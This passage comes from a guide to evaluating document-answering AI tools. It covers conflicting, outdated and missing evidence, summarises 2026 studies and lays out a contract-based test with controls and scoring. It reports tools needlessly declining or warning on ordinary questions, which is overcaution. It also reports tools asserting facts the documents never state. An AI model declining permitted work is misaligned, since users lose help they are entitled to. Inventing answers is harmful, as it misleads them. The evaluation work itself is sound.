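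The decision depends on how reliable the documents are. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show that a tool with a fixed rule for choosing between a document and its own knowledge has an average score of

πS₁ + (1 − π)S₀,

where π is the share of documents that are right, S₁ is its score when the document is right and S₀ its score when the document is wrong. With one Qwen model, methods that mostly followed the document had net scores (correct answers minus wrong ones) of 64 to 72 on right documents and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. For a tool with scores of 70 and −65, the average is 63 if 95% of the documents are right, but only 16 if 60% are. A company that asks about its own signed contracts can reasonably have the tool follow them. A tool that searches the web needs some way to doubt what it finds.

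A document can also be true but concern the wrong year, place or person. When Wang and colleagues supplied only such a document, the models switched from a right answer to the wrong one in 29% of cases, compared with 75% for a false document. Adding the correct document reduced these rates to 0.9% and 21%. Telling the models to use only documents that apply to the question roughly halved the errors from true but irrelevant documents, mainly by making the models abstain. The instruction also lowered accuracy, even when the correct document was present.

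### A newer version that replaces an older one

An outdated document was once correct, so it may contain no visible errors. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals in medical advice, law, software and platform policies. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any document, but got 74 of those wrong when given a single outdated document for each question.

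For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues asked four open models about the old document twice, once with a date on which its advice still applied and once with a later date. Changing only the date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table.

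A model may also use an old rule it learned in training. In an example from *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a DeepSeek model named a 1969 customs act as the legal basis for rule-making in May 2024. A 2023 act had replaced the 1969 act, and the model's prompt contained a provision from that later period.

Many companies keep a register of which documents are in force, but a register with gaps can be worse than none. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards. The models saw both the old standard and the new one, without the sentences saying that one had replaced the other. For 24 of the replaced standards, the researchers also added a line from a register that wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

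| | Outdated citations caught without the register | Caught with the faulty register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models could usually work out from the texts that one standard had replaced the other, but they trusted the register instead. When warned that the register was incomplete, the first three models again caught most of the outdated citations it had led them to miss, but they also raised false alarms again. With a correct register, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have done. A buyer whose contract system records the status of each contract should therefore remove a few entries for the test.

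### An answer that isn't there

A tool can report that something didn't happen when the documents just don't mention it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of someone who asked how much Green Fields Co. had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The documents covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the tool replied that the company "did not raise any funds".

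Ming and colleagues removed the answer from the documents for about 2,400 questions and told the models to reply "unknown" if they couldn't find it. All 18 models scored lower than on the original documents, by 14 to 68 percentage points. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model at declining questions with missing answers, and it declined 42.7% of them. It came only tenth of 13 at recognising conflicts, so a good result on one of these problems is weak evidence about the other. Instructions helped less with missing answers than with conflicts, making a statistically significant difference for only two of the 13 models.

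In another example from *Time Present and Time Past*, a model accepted a false premise when it answered from memory but rejected it when given the authoritative document.

Some models decline to answer too often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 was good at abstaining when the evidence was insufficient but also had the highest rate of needless abstention, at 26%. Warning a model about conflicts can also lower its accuracy on ordinary documents. When Ming and colleagues added their instruction about conflicts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on such documents fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. A test therefore needs ordinary questions as well as difficult ones.

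### A test with two versions of a contract

Suppose a catering company has two versions of its contract with a laundry, one with a notice period of 30 days and the other with 60 days. Both contain a clause under which the latest signed version replaces any earlier one. The tester gives the tool both versions and asks how much notice the company must give to end the contract.

The tester varies which version comes first, which has the later date, and whether the dates are visible. That makes eight combinations but only six different prompts, because swapping the dates doesn't change the prompt when they are hidden.

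| Dates shown | Order of the versions | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day version 2023, 60-day version 2025 | Try both | 60 days |
| 60-day version 2023, 30-day version 2025 | Try both | 30 days |
| None | Try both | Either 30 or 60 days, depending on which version is in force, with both cited |

To hide the dates, the tester has to remove them from the file names and file properties as well as the text. If the product runs its own search, the tester can put both versions in one file and test them in each order. The tester should also check that both passages reached the model, because it can't report a conflict with a version that the search missed.

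Each conflict also needs matched controls, which are nearly identical prompts without an unresolved conflict. The correct answer to all three controls is 30 days, and the tester again tries both orders.

- Both versions set a notice period of 30 days.
- The 30-day version dates from 2023 and the 60-day version from 2025, but the question asks how much notice the company had to give in June 2024.
- The 60-day document is a later amendment that covers only the company's kitchen in Hull, and the question concerns its kitchen in Leeds.

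The second control adapts one that Shah and colleagues used. In their pilot study, it showed that one model objected to almost every old document, even those in force on the date in question. The third control resembles their examples in which a later standard updates an earlier one without replacing it.

With the controls, a tool can't do well by following a simple shortcut.

| Shortcut | Dated versions (4 prompts) | Undated versions (2) | Controls (6) | Total |
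|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use whichever document comes first | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 of 12 |
| Give the longer period | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 of 12 |
| Use the document with the latest date | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 of 12 |
| Always report a conflict | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 12 |

If the test consisted only of the two undated prompts, a tool that always reported a conflict would get a perfect score.

The same contract can supply the other cases. To test a missing answer, the tester deletes the notice clause from both versions. To test a false premise, the tester asks why the 2025 version removed the right to end the contract early, although it didn't. To test a document that departs from common usage, the tester uses a contract that requires two months' notice and defines a month as 28 days, so the correct answer is 56 days. The matching controls keep the notice clause, ask about a change that the 2025 version did make, and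 use the ordinary meaning of a month.

### Scoring two tools

A reply that fails can mislead the reader or merely waste their time, so the tester should count these separately.

| Case | Pass | Silent error | Unhelpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated versions disagree | Gives and cites both periods | Gives only one period | Declines without giving either period |
| Unusual definition | 56 days | 60 days | Declines to answer |
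| Newer version replaces older | Gives the period in force, whether or not it mentions the old one | Gives only the old period | Reports a conflict without resolving it |
| Missing answer or false premise | Abstains or corrects the premise | Invents a period or accepts the premise | Reports a conflict between the versions |
| Control | Correct answer without a warning | Wrong answer | Declines or reports a conflict |

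A tool that gives only one of two undated periods may happen to pick the one in force. The answer still counts as a silent error, because the documents didn't support the choice and the reader had no reason to check it.

Suppose the buyer repeats the test with other contracts until they have 40 questions for each case and 160 controls. The results below are invented.

| | First tool | Second tool |
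|---|---|---|
| Undated versions disagree (40) | 6 | 36 |
| Unusual definition (40) | 36 | 34 |
| Newer version replaces older (40) | 34 | 32 |
| Missing answer or false premise (40) | 22 | 36 |
| Controls (160) | 158 | 118 |
| **All questions passed (320)** | **256 (80%)** | **256 (80%)** |
| Silent errors | 62 | 22 |
| Unhelpful replies | 2 | 42 |

Both tools are 80% accurate, but they fail in different ways. The first usually chooses one side of a conflict and often answers when the information is missing. The second catches most of these problems but gives a needless warning or declines to answer on about a quarter of the controls.

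Which tool is better depends on how often the problems come up. If they affect 50 of every 1,000 questions, in equal proportions, the first tool would make about 19 silent errors and give 12 unhelpful replies, while the second would make about 7 silent errors and give 249 unhelpful replies. The second would therefore prevent about 12 silent errors but give about 237 more unhelpful replies, or about 19 for each error prevented. If each unhelpful reply takes up 10 minutes of staff time, preventing one error takes about three hours. This would be worthwhile if a typical error meant missing a deadline and paying for another year of laundry, but not if it meant correcting an email. In practice, the second tool would probably give fewer unhelpful replies than this, because some of the controls are harder than everyday questions.

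The buyer should also repeat the test with an added instruction, such as "If the documents give different answers, report both and cite them". *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a similar pair of prompts. Both ask for a report on some documents, but only one asks the model to acknowledge conflicts. If the instruction fixes most of the first tool's silent errors without adding many needless warnings, the buyer can include it in the product's settings.

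### Whether planted conflicts are realistic

A vendor could object that the tester made up the conflicts and that real ones look different. Some research is open to this objection. Su and colleagues, for example, had a language model write texts supporting altered claims, such as one that made Elon Musk the chief executive of Google in 2035. A planted change may be easier to spot than a real one if it clashes with the rest of the document, but it may also be harder, because real amendments often mention what they replace.

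Miao and colleagues found that models recognised 36.0% of 27 conflicts that had occurred naturally in the company data and 32.2% of 282 that the researchers had planted. The difference was not statistically significant, but 27 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the researchers treated rates within 20 percentage points of each other as equivalent.

The buyer can answer the objection better by including real conflicts from its past work. Staff can quickly list discrepancies they remember or find in old emails, but somebody already noticed those, so they are probably easier than average. A less biased method is to draw files at random from those with more than one version and have an expert compare the clauses that matter. If 24 of 400 such files contain a conflict, the buyer has 24 real test cases and an estimate that about 6% of these files have one.

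Experts still have to establish the right answer to each case, which can be difficult with real records. Shah and colleagues also studied Indian regulations on rooftop solar panels, but their answer key, prepared with AI help, failed their own quality checks. They based their main results on the internet standards instead, because the publisher records every replacement.

To make a matched control for a real conflict, the tester can copy the files and correct one version so that the two agree. Planted conflicts are still useful for finding out why a tool fails, because the tester can change one detail at a time. If a tool passes 90% of the planted conflicts but only half of the real ones, the buyer should rely on the second figure and look for what made the real ones harder, such as a poor scan or a change in an appendix.
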